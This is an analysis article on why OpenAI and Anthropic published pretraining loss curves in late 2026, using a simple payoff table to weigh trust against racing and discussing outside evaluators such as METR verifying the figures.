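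The benefits to OpenAI are easier to see. It published the chart six days after California sued it for allegedly misleading the public about its precautions, when credit for openness would have been useful. Daniel Kokotajlo, a critic and former employee, thanked it for sharing more than Anthropic had. OpenAI also got to choose the measure that others would discuss. A limit on pretraining loss would leave companies free to continue the later training that had produced most of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and 2025. But Pachocki acknowledged this gap himself, which makes it less likely that he was trying to exploit it.

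Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares, could show investors that its unreleased models were improving. It also avoided looking more secretive than its main competitor.

Both disclosures are weak evidence of care. A careless company with good results could publish the same chart after a few days of staff work. It would have less reason to do so if it did not want other companies to slow down, but praise and publicity might be enough. A careless company would give up far more by making an enforceable promise to stop at a given loss, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic made one in these articles. OpenAI had not even made a specific proposal, according to its employees.

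The curves are better evidence of capability, but only for readers who trust the companies' measurements. METR, an outside organisation, may be able to check Anthropic's. It studied the company's pretraining data in the autumn, and the AI policy lawyer Nathan Calvin suspects that the unredacted version of its report contains equivalent loss figures. If so, Anthropic would have risked contradiction by publishing a false curve, although METR's duty of confidentiality might have limited what it could say.

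### Trust or a race

Competitors find it hard to exchange such information, as a simple example shows. Suppose a company gains 3 units from seeing a rival's curve and loses 2 from revealing its own.

| | Rival publishes | Rival stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Company publishes | 3 − 2 = 1 | −2 |
| Company stays silent | 3 | 0 |

Both companies are better off if both publish than if neither does. But in a single exchange, each does better by staying silent, whatever the other does. If the exchange repeats and one company's silence would end the arrangement, that company gains 2 units now but loses 1 in every later round. It then does better by staying silent only if it expects fewer than two later rounds.

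OpenAI published first, so Anthropic could have read OpenAI's curve and kept its own secret, but it published 12 days later. In the example, that reply immediately loses the company 2 units, which it must expect to recover through later exchanges or a better reputation. Kaplan said he was eager to collaborate on shared measures, and according to oaoage, Anthropic intends to share data with OpenAI and other developers. Its reply is therefore modest evidence that it wants the exchanges to continue.

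Public pressure also made silence more damaging. Mowshowitz called on Anthropic to publish its own figures or explain why it thought the measure was poor. METR's Ajeya Cotra hoped other companies would follow OpenAI. METR had seen Anthropic's records of its progress for a review a month earlier but could not publish most of them, so readers knew the records existed. If Calvin is right that they included loss figures, Anthropic changed its mind about publishing those figures soon after OpenAI published its own. That would suggest that Anthropic could tolerate the harm from revealing them, or that staying silent had become more harmful.

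Before November, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already given internal figures for three other measures: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Pachocki's article linked to an essay by Dario Amodei on slowing frontier AI development. The two companies have responded to each other's disclosures, but each has chosen which figures to publish, and they have not agreed on a common set.

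The same information could still feed a race. Each company now knows that the other has a stronger model in reserve, and neither has committed to holding its model back. In December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing limits but had not agreed on any. If they reach an agreement, the curves will help them monitor it, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Otherwise, each company will have helped its closest competitor work out how fast it needs to move.

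### Whether others have followed

Mowshowitz also asked Google and other leading developers to publish their pretraining losses. As of early December, OpenAI and Anthropic appear to be the only large closed developers to have done so. Mowshowitz argued that the figures need not be comparable between companies at first, because each company's own trend matters most. A company worried about comparison with its rivals could therefore publish its trend without creating an obvious ranking.

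Developers who release the pretrained version of an open model have in effect already disclosed its loss, because anyone with enough computing power can measure the model on any text, as Ivanov did, and adjust for its tokenizer. Ivanov left out DeepSeek V4 Pro because it was too big for his machine, but someone with better equipment could test it without asking DeepSeek.

Closed developers could let an outside evaluator run a similar test. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily create a shared dataset for all the leading companies. The evaluator would keep the text secret so no company could train on it, and would publish the loss per character. It would need grey-box access to the models' token probabilities. Some companies may refuse this access because it can reveal a model's size. Pachocki's article does not name an organisation to run such a test or decide whether a company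 has crossed a limit.
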